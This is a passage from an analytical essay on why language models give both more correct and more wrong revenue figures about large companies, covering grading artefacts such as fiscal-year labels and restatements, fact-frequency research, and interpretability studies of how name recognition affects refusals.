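Suppose every question has the same probability $p$ of a correct answer and the same probability $q$ of a wrong one, whatever the company or year and independently of the other questions. A company with $n$ years in the data gets $np$ correct answers and $nq$ wrong ones on average. If $p$ and $q$ are both 30%, a company listed for 5 years averages 1.5 of each, and one listed for 40 years averages 12 of each. The dots would slope upwards even though the probabilities are the same for every company.

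There is also an effect in the opposite direction, because a year that the model gets right is a year it can't get wrong. The covariance, which is positive when two counts tend to rise together, combines both effects:

$$\text{covariance of correct and wrong counts} = pq\,\big(\text{variance of } n - \text{mean of } n\big).$$

The mean of $n$ is about 11.2 years. The paper doesn't report the variance, but the 430 companies with data for all 43 years, each about 32 years above the mean, alone contribute about 25 to it. The covariance must therefore be positive under these assumptions, and the plot would show an upward trend even if neither size nor fame made any difference.

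The colours in the plot show average market capitalisation, but they don't remove the problem, because larger companies were probably on the market for more years. Plotting the share of years instead of the number would help, but it would still mix companies listed only in the 1980s with companies listed only in the 2010s, and the models answered far more questions about the later period.

A fairer version would use only the 430 companies with complete data. They all have the same number of years from the same period, so if the model's chances of giving a right or wrong answer were the same for every company, companies with more correct years would tend to have slightly fewer wrong ones. An upward trend among them would be evidence that the model tends to give more right answers and more wrong answers about the same companies.

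## When a figure marked wrong was not invented

A model that gives Apple's 2020 revenue when asked about 2021 is wrong but has not invented the number. The 10% limit that Shah and colleagues used ignores where a number came from, so their wrong answers may include real figures for another year, another company or another definition of revenue. If such mix-ups are more common for large companies, they could explain some of the rise in wrong answers without any increase in invented figures.

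### Figures from a neighbouring year

One of the study's prompts includes Apple's revenue for 2018 to 2022 as an example. The table shows those figures in billions of dollars, along with the error a model would make by giving the figure for an adjacent year.

| Year asked about | Recorded revenue | Error with the previous year's figure | Error with the next year's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 265.6 | – | 2.0% |
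| 2019 | 260.2 | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| 2020 | 274.5 | 5.2% | 33.3% |
| 2021 | 365.8 | 25.0% | 7.8% |
| 2022 | 394.3 | 7.2% | – |

Six of these eight slips would count as correct, and the two between 2020 and 2021, when Apple's revenue rose by a third, would count as hallucinations.

More generally, if revenue has grown by a fraction $g$ since the previous year, the previous year's figure is too low by $g/(1+g)$, so it passes if growth was below about 11%. The next year's figure passes if revenue grows by less than 10% that year.

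A single remembered figure can therefore add to the counts of both correct answers and hallucinations. If a model has learned only that Apple's revenue was once about $260 billion and gives that number for all five years, it scores three correct answers and two hallucinations.

### Financial years with two names

Many companies end their financial year in a month other than December, and they number these years differently. The clothing company Lululemon calls its year ending on 31 January 2026 fiscal 2025, according to *Is there a data field or a formula that retrieves fiscal year*, a post on a forum for users of LSEG's financial data. Nvidia instead names a year that ends in January after the calendar year in which it ends.

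Databases need one rule for labelling every company's financial years. Compustat dates any financial year that ends between January and May by the previous calendar year. According to BetterInvesting's *Why does the fiscal year seem out of date?*, Morningstar, another data company, does the same, so it lists the drug distributor McKesson's year to March 2016 as 2015.

Nvidia's revenue shows how much this can matter. Nvidia calls the year to 28 January 2024 fiscal 2024. It reported revenue of $60.9 billion for that year (Nvidia, 2024) and $130.5 billion for fiscal 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). Its earlier annual reports give $16.7 billion for fiscal 2021, $26.9 billion for fiscal 2022 and $27.0 billion for fiscal 2023. In the table, the model answers every question with the figure Nvidia gives for the fiscal year with the same number as the year in the question.

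| Year in the question | Compustat's rule | Nvidia's own label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $26.9 billion | $16.7 billion | 38% |
| 2022 | $27.0 billion | $26.9 billion | 0.2% |
| 2023 | $60.9 billion | $27.0 billion | 56% |
| 2024 | $130.5 billion | $60.9 billion | 53% |

Only the first two rows fall within the period of the study. For 2021, a model that repeated Nvidia's own figure would be marked as hallucinating. For 2022, the same mismatch would go unnoticed, because Nvidia's revenue hardly changed that year.

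This assumes Shah and colleagues took the year from Compustat's financial-year field, though they don't say so. If they used the calendar year in which the accounts end, Nvidia's labels would match and Lululemon's would not.

Year labels cause many errors when AI systems look up figures. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents for 500 specific company figures and gave them access to a database run by Daloopa, the researchers' employer. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, answered 90.8% correctly. Of its 46 errors, 29 involved the wrong period and 9 a similar but different measure, such as gross instead of net production. Daloopa calls the year from April 2022 to March 2023 "2022", but the agent requested "2023". For companies outside the US, the agent answered 95.8% of questions correctly when the financial year ended in December, but only 64.7% when it ended in March,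 though only 17 questions involved a March year-end.

These agents had little need to invent anything, so period errors made up a large share of their few mistakes. A model answering from memory makes far more mistakes, and for more reasons, so the share of period errors in the revenue study could be much lower.

### Restated revenue and other definitions

Companies sometimes restate an earlier year's figures, usually after selling or spinning off part of the business. Shah and colleagues kept only companies with data in Compustat's "Standardized" format. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *WRDS COMPUSTAT February 2026* (2026), a presentation by the database's owner, annual figures in this format come from the original filing for that year and any amendments to it. Later restatements go into a separate format.

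One of the presentation's examples is IBM, which spun off its infrastructure business, Kyndryl, in 2021 and restated its results for 2019 and 2020. IBM's annual report for 2020 gives revenue of $73.6 billion, but the next year's report gives $55.2 billion for 2020. If a model had learned the second figure, its answer would be 25% below the first and would count as a hallucination, even though the figure came from IBM's own accounts.

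Models may also blend the first published and revised versions of a figure. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past growth rates of US GDP, which statisticians revise several times. When they asked for the fully revised figures, the model's answers were best described as a weighted average, with about 59% of the weight on the revised figures and 41% on the first published ones. When they asked for the first published figures, those received 66% of the weight and the revised ones 34%. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that figures from the following quarter influenced the answers.

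If a model blended IBM's two reported figures, it might answer $64 billion, which matches neither report. But blending may be much rarer for revenue, because company restatements are not routine the way GDP revisions are.

Shah and colleagues chose revenue partly because it appears directly in company filings, whereas a financial ratio would also have tested the model's arithmetic. But revenue has more than one definition. For banks, BetterInvesting recommends subtracting interest expense from interest income before adding other income. If a bank earns $10 billion in interest, pays $4 billion in interest and has $3 billion of other income, its revenue is $13 billion before subtracting interest expense and $9 billion after, which is 31% lower.

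*Analysis of Fortune 100*, a blog post about company filings, notes that the oil companies Exxon and Marathon and about 157 others include non-operating revenue in the total revenue they report. This affects the grade only if that non-operating revenue is large enough to push the answer past the 10% limit.

### Mergers and changed names

The questions identify companies by name, but a name can pass from one company to another. SBC Communications bought AT&T Corp. in 2005 and renamed itself AT&T Inc. A question about AT&T's revenue in 1998 could therefore refer to SBC, which had about $29 billion that year, or to the old AT&T, which had about $53 billion. Compustat still has both sets of accounts because it keeps a merged company's history under its own permanent code. The researchers can use that code to tell the two companies apart, but the question gives the model only the name.

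Shah and colleagues don't state whether their questions used each company's latest name or its name at the time, and either can cause problems. Philip Morris Companies became Altria in 2003, and "Philip Morris" now often means the international tobacco business that Altria spun off in 2008. A question about Altria in 1990 uses a name the company didn't have yet, but a question about Philip Morris may lead the model to the wrong business. If an old legal name is obscure, the model may not recognise it and may abstain, which would not add to the wrong answers.

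The group also linked the revenue data to share prices using names, tickers and other identifiers. A faulty link would give a company the wrong size but wouldn't affect the grade, because the name in the question and the recorded revenue both came from Compustat.

### The check of 100 answers

The researchers' manual check of 100 replies does not address any of these problems, because it tested only whether their program had extracted the revenue figures correctly. The check found no failures, so the program's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is low enough for this purpose. The researchers also noted that the model had no difficulty understanding the question.

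But a program can correctly extract "$16.7 billion" from a reply about Nvidia and still mark it wrong because of a year label. Finding such cases requires tracing where each number marked wrong might have come from. Kim and Huang did something close to this when they reviewed all 524 answers that their automatic grader had rejected from agents with database access, and found the grader at fault in 13 cases, or 2.5%. Their questions came with a source document and an explicit period, so a similar review of the revenue study might well find more grading errors.

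### Whether these errors grow with company size

Grading problems explain the pattern only if they affect a larger share of questions about large companies than about small ones. This is plausible, because a model can give the right number for the wrong year only if it knows that other year's figure, and it probably knows more figures for large companies. Large companies may also restate their accounts more often, because they have more businesses to sell. On the other hand, a large company's revenue tends to change by a smaller percentage each year, so a figure from the wrong year is more likely to be close enough to pass as correct.

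Research on Compustat gives little support to the idea. *Lost in Standardization* (Du, Huddart and Jiang, 2021) compared the database with companies' own machine-readable filings for 19,615 company-years between 2012 and 2018. The differences tended to be greater for smaller and faster-growing companies. The abstract of the published version emphasises complex financial reporting instead, which could mean greater differences for large companies. However, the study mainly concerned accruals (the gap between profit and cash flow), and revenue should need less adjustment.

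The revenue study's own coefficients are more informative. In one check, Shah and colleagues raised the error limit for GPT-4o's correct answers from 10% to 20%. This reclassifies some wrong answers as correct but cannot change how often the model answers, so the increase in the share of correct answers is the share of questions on which GPT-4o was between 10% and 20% off. The estimates below, like the earlier ones, leave out the year effects.

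| Market capitalisation | Correct, 10% limit | Wrong, 10% limit | Off by 10–20% | Off by 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3% | 21% | 2% | 18% |
| $1 billion | 7% | 22% | 5% | 17% |
| $10 billion | 16% | 24% | 11% | 13% |
| $100 billion | 32% | 26% | 16% | 10% |

By these estimates, as companies get larger, GPT-4o's near misses increase by more than its wrong answers overall, while errors of 20% or more become less common. With a 5% limit, wrong answers would rise steeply, from 22% to 38%. Whether GPT-4o "hallucinates more" about large companies therefore seems to depend on the error limit the researchers chose.

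The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from subtracting separately fitted curves and assume that the regression on wrong answers covers all questions. If it covers only failures, large errors fall even faster. The calculation is possible only for GPT-4o, whose wrong answers rise less than those of most other models in the study. For Llama-3-8B, whose wrong answers may rise from 13% to 47% of questions, near misses would have to be extremely common to account for the increase.

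A near miss may also come from remembering the right figure imprecisely, or estimating it from the company's general size, rather than from mixing up years. Still, a figure that is 15% off is a very different failure from one that is ten times too high. Shah and colleagues plotted the size of GPT-4o's errors by year but not by company size.

### A better way to grade

The first improvement would be to record the size of each error instead of only whether it passes a limit. The logarithm of the ratio between the model's figure and the recorded one works well, because a figure that is double the recorded one and a figure that is half of it are then equally far from zero. This also makes unit mistakes easy to spot, since a model that writes "million" for "billion" will be off by a factor of 1,000.

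A program could then compare each wrong figure with the same company's revenue in neighbouring years, under both ways of naming the year. After that it could check for matches with restated figures, other definitions of revenue and companies with similar names. Benchmarks for systems that read financial documents already separate some of these cases. *FinSAgent* (2026) distinguishes fabricated numbers from data for the wrong period, and *Fin-RATE* (2026) has separate categories for the wrong period, the wrong company and the wrong measure. These benchmarks have an easier task because graders can look for the number in the documents. When a model answers from memory, a match only suggests where the figure came from.

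Some matches will be accidental. If a model picks a number at random from a tenfold range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 0.9% chance of landing within 1% of a given figure in that range. With 20 figures to compare, the chance of at least one match rises to roughly one in six. The list of candidates should therefore be short and the tolerance much tighter than 10%. Researchers could also compare the same wrong answers with the figures of an unrelated company of similar revenue to see how many match by luck.

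Answers marked correct need a similar check, because a model can often pass by repeating last year's figure. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) introduces a benchmark of economic and financial facts that counts a numerical fact as evidence of knowledge only if repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. After such controls, 1,340 of its 2,226 facts count. The benchmark also scores answers against the values published at the time, so that later revisions don't affect the scores. An equivalent check for revenue would separately score years in which sales changed by well over 10%.

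Researchers could sort the wrong answers in the existing replies into year slips, other matches, near misses and unexplained figures, and calculate how often each type occurs at each company size. If unexplained figures also become more common as companies get larger, grading cannot be the whole explanation.

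## What the frequency of facts in training predicts

Grading problems probably do not explain every wrong figure, so the training text is the next possible cause to examine. According to the frequency account, a model is more likely to recall a fact the more often the training text states it. The simplest version of the account does not consider how often the text names the company.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, wrote the relation as a formula. If the training text states a fact $x$ times, the probability that a model gets it right is

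$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is higher for models that need fewer repetitions. They fitted the formula to eight small models that they had trained on English Wikipedia, using a test in which the model picks one of several answers. For the best of the eight, $\alpha$ is 0.120. Its curve gives a probability of 12% for a fact that the text never states, 34% after 10 statements, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase removes about a quarter of the remaining failures. The curve is too low for very common facts, since the same model got 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 statements right.

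### Counting the documents that state a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to label the people, places and things in several training sets. For each question in a quiz, they counted the documents that named both its subject and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough. Of 300 counted documents that they read, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant. Even so, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% for questions with about 10 documents to more than 55% for those with about 10,000.

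To test whether questions about common facts are just easier, the group compared the models with people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text. The people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, where the models did worst. The group then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, which the model mostly got wrong both times. This is good evidence that repetition itself improves recall.

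Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to collect, the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Page views reflect how famous the subject is, and only indirectly how often the training text states the fact. On 14,000 questions, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the latest GPT-3 model they tested and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo 20B, a much smaller model, answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the scores were 19% and 16%, so most of the larger model's advantage came from better-known subjects.

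Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied how OLMo-7B, a fully open model, recalls 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer. Across all the languages, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

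That is extremely high, but it concerns the probability of recall, which one can presumably estimate only from groups of facts. Individual facts are harder to predict. For English, the best simple rule predicted that OLMo would recall a fact if at least 108 documents contained it, and was right for 82% of the facts. But OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been right almost as often. In Catalan, OLMo recalled 384 facts whose counts were below the cutoff for that language. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to what the model had learned from English text, so a count of direct statements can miss some of the training text that helps a model recall a fact.

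OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training text, so outsiders can't count the revenue figures in it. But Kandpal and colleagues found that five open text collections gave similar counts for the same quiz questions, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Researchers could use an open collection to estimate how often each company's revenue appears, although coverage of company filings may vary more between collections than coverage of quiz facts.

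### When the model has to answer

If a model answers every question, the frequency account predicts that wrong figures will be rarer for large companies, whose revenue presumably appears in more documents. Shah and colleagues found the opposite. The predicted effect is clear in the multiple-choice test that Christoph and colleagues used, where models gave wrong answers for 67% to 74% of the facts stated fewer than 1,024 times but only 11% to 21% of the more common ones.

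For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic publishing and general knowledge, and told 16 models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident. They sorted the subjects into three groups by popularity, using measures such as votes and page views, so that each group had a third of the total popularity. The most popular group therefore contains only a few subjects, while the least popular contains a huge number. Each cell in the table gives the results for the three groups, from least to most popular. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

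| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19.0% → 40.3% | 15.9% → 23.3% | 65.1% → 36.4% | 46% → 37% |
| ChatGPT | 9.5% → 29.4% | 10.5% → 17.2% | 80.0% → 53.4% | 53% → 37% |
| Flan-T5-11B | 2.0% → 7.6% | 16.5% → 23.7% | 81.5% → 68.7% | 89% → 76% |
| Llama 2-70B | 6.1% → 16.2% | 38.6% → 30.3% | 55.3% → 53.5% | 86% → 65% |
| LLaMA-33B | 8.8% → 26.0% | 88.6% → 72.8% | 2.6% → 1.2% | 91% → 74% |

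For GPT-4, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, right and wrong answers both become more common as subjects become more popular, so the pattern in the revenue study isn't limited to revenue or to numbers. All three models abstain much less on popular subjects. Llama 2-70B abstains on slightly more than half of the questions at every level of popularity, and LLaMA-33B almost never abstains, so their wrong answers become rarer as popularity rises. Every model in the table learned more about popular subjects, but only some also answered more often, and fact frequency alone doesn't explain that difference.

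GPT-4's wrong answers also show signs of rising and then falling with popularity, as expected when abstentions run out. On the most popular tenth of questions in the top group, it gave more correct answers (46.0%) and fewer wrong ones (21.4%) than in the group as a whole. On films, the subject it did best on, its share of wrong answers rose from 14.7% for the least popular group to 16.9% for the middle one, then fell to 14.8% for the most popular.

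In another test, Sun and colleagues got ChatGPT to give both more correct answers and more wrong ones by changing only the prompt. Their usual prompt included an unrelated question and its answer as an example. When they instead used an example of the same type as the question being asked, correct answers about the least popular subjects rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, and wrong answers from 10.5% to 20.2%. Some of the new correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Others were presumably facts that the model had already stored but had not given under the first prompt, so a low score can understate what a model has learned from frequent repetition.

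### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model will invent facts even if its training text contains no errors. The proof uses the Good–Turing method, which estimates how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 revenue statements, and 200 of them give a figure that appears nowhere else in the text. The method then estimates that about 20% of the revenue statements in new documents will give figures absent from the training text.

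A model that is calibrated in their sense produces unseen statements about as often as new documents do, which here is 20% of the time. But the model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. Roughly,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small error terms}.$$

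*Innovation* (2026) restates the assumptions behind this bound. True facts have to be sparse among the plausible statements. Given the training text, every unseen statement has to be equally likely to be true, although a weaker version allows some variation. Unseen statements also have to be equally likely to appear in new text. Kalai and Vempala also showed that the bound can't be made much stronger. They constructed a calibrated algorithm that repeats facts from its training text and makes up others at the right rate, and its hallucination rate is close to the share of facts seen once.

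Revenue fits these assumptions badly. If a company sold $40 billion of goods last year, $41 billion is far more likely to be true for this year than $4 billion. The bound also applies to text that a model produces freely, whereas Shah and colleagues asked specific questions of models that had received further training. Even if the bound roughly applied, it would not predict more invention about large companies. Figures that appear only once are probably more common for small companies, whose accounts few people quote.

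Experiments support the general relation but not an exact formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the strength of the relation varied considerably with the model's type and size and with the data. Hallucinations became rarer when the researchers deliberately miscalibrated a model so that it concentrated probability on facts it had learned well.

### A famous name and a rarely stated figure

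The frequency account can fit the revenue study if we also assume that a model is more likely to guess a figure it can't recall when it has often seen the company's name.

The table uses invented numbers for one large and one small company. It assumes that no guess happens to be right.

| Question | Documents naming the company | Documents giving the figure | Guesses if it can't recall | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
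|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, 2017 | 2,000,000 | 3,000 | 60% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Large company, 1987 | 2,000,000 | 2 | 60% | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Small company, 2017 | 400 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Small company, 1987 | 400 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Averaged over the two years, the model gives the right figure for the large company 42.5% of the time and a wrong one 34.5% of the time. For the small company, it is right 5% of the time and wrong 9.5% of the time. Both right and wrong answers are more common for the large company, and most of the wrong answers about that company concern 1987. If the model had to answer every question, it would be wrong more often about the small company (95% of the time) than about the large one (57.5%).

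Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents naming only a question's subject also generally predicted accuracy. This was not true for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A famous name therefore seems to give a model little help in recalling a rarely stated fact. These counts don't show whether recognizing the name makes a model more willing to guess.

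### What GPT-4o remembers about share prices

The closest evidence on company figures concerns share prices. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for month-end closing prices from January 1990 to September 2023. They divided companies into five groups by market capitalisation and drew 50 from each group every year. The model had to give a precise answer and its confidence in a fixed format, but it could withhold the price. The proportions of questions with no answer are calculated from the published counts, which include a few cases of missing data.

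| Size group | Average error, all years | No answer, all years | Average error, 2014–2023 | No answer, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 24.7% | 36% | 15.2% | 1.7% |
| Second | 19.2% | 34% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Third | 17.1% | 29% | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Fourth | 14.2% | 27% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Largest | 11.3% | 19% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o answered more often about larger companies and was closer to the true price when it did, as we would expect if large companies' prices appear more often in the training text. The researchers reported the average error, not the share of prices outside a fixed limit, so we can't tell for certain whether wrong answers were more common for larger companies. GPT-4o answered about 27% more often for the largest group than for the smallest, so wrong prices would be more common in the largest group only if the share of answers outside the limit was less than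 about a fifth lower there. The average error was more than half lower, so wrong prices probably were not more common, although a few enormous errors can distort an average.

The year affects how often the model answers even more than company size does. The counts imply that before 2014 the model gave no price in about 51% of cases for the smallest companies and 28% for the largest, but from 2014 it almost always answered, even for the smallest. In the revenue study, too, the models gave more wrong answers per failure for recent years. The invented example above doesn't fit these results, because in it the name alone determines how readily the model guesses. To fit them, the account has to make guessing also depend on the year, or on some faint memory of the figure itself.

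Fame does not guarantee accurate recall either. The model's average error on share prices was 0.4% for Meta, which went public in 2012, but 36% for Apple, whose prices in the test go back to 1990. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the older data may be diluted in the training text. If so, Apple's name would be very common there, but its older prices would rarely be stated. Nearly all of Apple's error comes from prices that are too low, and the company has split its shares four times since 1990, so some of the model's answers may also be real prices that a data provider had adjusted downward for those splits.

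The researchers also point out that a test of recall shows only the minimum a model has stored, since another prompt might bring out more. When they supplied the prices for the previous two months, the average error for the smallest companies fell from 24.7% to 10.8%, and the number of missing answers fell from 6,828 to 565. But most of this improvement need not come from memory, because last month's price is a good guess for this month's. Supplying earlier prices also reduced the average error from 98% to 26% for months after the training data ended, whose prices the model could not have memorised.

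### Companies with little news coverage

Sparse coverage also seems to hurt forecasts. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to forecast share prices and earnings for 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The forecast date was about six months after the models' training data ended. GPT-4.1's errors were about 12% larger than DeepSeek's for prices and 68% larger for earnings per share. The average company had about 27 articles in the Chinese financial media that the researchers tracked and fewer than 2 in the US media.

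GPT-4.1 was also more optimistic, especially about companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in China. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave both models summaries of the Chinese news, and there was no significant difference for US companies. This suggests GPT-4.1 lacked information about the Chinese companies.

These were forecasts, so neither model could have memorised the answers, and both models gave one for every company. The result therefore fits the simple prediction that less text about a company leads to larger errors when a model has to answer. It has no bearing on whether a model that could decline to answer would give more wrong answers about companies it has read more about.

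### Medical codes

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found that frequency barely predicted hallucination. The study asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for the codes that SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, assigns to terms in hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between how common a medical concept was and how often the models invented a code for it was −0.04. This correlation is statistically significant because the study covered so many concepts, but it accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation.

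This is weaker evidence against the frequency account than it seems. The researchers measured frequency in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training text. Doctors write "hypertension" in their notes without its SNOMED code, so the count shows how common the concept is, not how often it appears with the code the model must recall. Counting mentions of a company to predict whether a model recalls its revenue would have the same problem.

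Born and colleagues also counted a code as a hallucination only if it did not exist in the current US edition, so a real code for the wrong condition did not count. When they marked the terms for GPT-5.2 in advance, about 30% of its codes were correct and 14% did not exist, which leaves about 56% that were real but wrong. Frequency might predict those errors better.

Many of the terms that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW. Hospital notes are full of these abbreviations, but their numerical codes are probably much rarer in ordinary text. If so, the abbreviations resemble a famous company whose name appears often but whose 1987 revenue is rarely stated.

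## Recognising the name and deciding to answer

The frequency account fits the revenue study only if a model guesses more readily about a company whose name it has often seen. Experiments on the internal activity of models suggest how this could happen. At least one model declines to answer questions by default, which researchers in this area usually call refusal. A familiar name can switch that default off even if the model hasn't stored the fact it needs to answer.

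### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer.

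One of their prompts concerned the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know. When they gave Haiku the start of a sentence to continue, with no chat format, it named pickleball. When they put the same question to it in the chat format, it apologised and replied that it had no definite record of him. The group's account of the difference has four steps:

1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. This seems to happen by default for any question from a user.
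2. A name activates "unknown name" features, apparently also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned about the person, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. Those features suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers.

For Michael Jordan all four steps occur, and the model answers "Basketball". For Batkin the process stops after the second.

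The third step can go wrong because a model may have learned a lot about a person without having learned the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan, while no "known answer" features were active for Batson.

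To test this account, the group changed the features. Activating the "known answer" features made the model name seemingly random sports for Batkin, such as chess, and invent a paper for Batson. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. For Karpathy, the model refused to answer once the suppression was strong enough, which is good evidence that these features helped cause the wrong answer.

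Some interventions failed, however. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The successful interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The Karpathy example therefore shows that a familiar name can lead to a wrong answer, but we can't infer from it how many wrong answers arise this way.

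### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, an earlier study of far more names, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked Google's open Gemma 2 models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

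They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into many features of which only a few are active at once. For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of known names that activate it} - \text{share of unknown names that activate it}.$$

To find a feature for known names in general, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They reversed the subtraction to find a feature for unknown names. "Michael Jordan" activates the first feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the second. As a check, they tested both features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, 6% of these titles activated the known-name feature and 53% activated the unknown-name feature.

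The group next tested whether these features affect refusals. They used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it processes a question. On questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every time. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature's pattern greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly.

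The results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker. In the Llama model, strengthening the known-name feature did not reduce refusals at all. This matters for the revenue study because Llama 3.1 8B is closely related to the Llama-3-8B that Shah and colleagues tested. Making a name seem more familiar is also the intervention that most resembles moving from a small company to a large one.

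The features came from the base model, before any chat training, yet they changed refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing recognition signal, which depends on the name rather than the particular fact.

Recognising a name may also help the model recall facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-name feature made later attention layers draw less information from the name, while strengthening the known-name feature made them draw more. A familiar name could therefore lead to more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

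In this study, a name counts as "known" if the model could recall facts about it, so the experiment does not separate recognising a name from knowing facts about what it names. To explain wrong answers about large companies, we need cases where the model recognises the name but does not know the answer.

### Recognising athletes and getting them wrong

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides many such cases. Brzezinka tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. He recorded the model's internal activity before it began its answer, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on that activity to separate the famous names from the invented ones.

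His measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen famous name a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in every category at every model size. It did equally well on famous and obscure real athletes, so the odd look of invented names can't be the main reason for its high scores.

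The table compares recognition with the number of famous athletes each model described correctly. The strict count required all five sampled answers to be entirely right. The lenient count allowed harmless omissions but no major invented achievements.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous vs invented athletes | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
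| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones about as well as the largest, but it almost always made a mistake when describing the famous ones. In a typical error, it credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world title he never won.

Brzezinka also trained probes to tell which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. Randomly shuffled labels gave scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, because there were only 42 athletes and the best layer was chosen afterwards, so most of these results are close to what chance would produce. The 0.93, for the largest model, may reflect a real signal. Familiarity is a poor guide to whether an answer about a famous subject will be right. Cheang and colleagues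 found that as subjects become more popular, both correct answers and wrong answers based on learned associations become more common.

### Models that recognise names but never refuse

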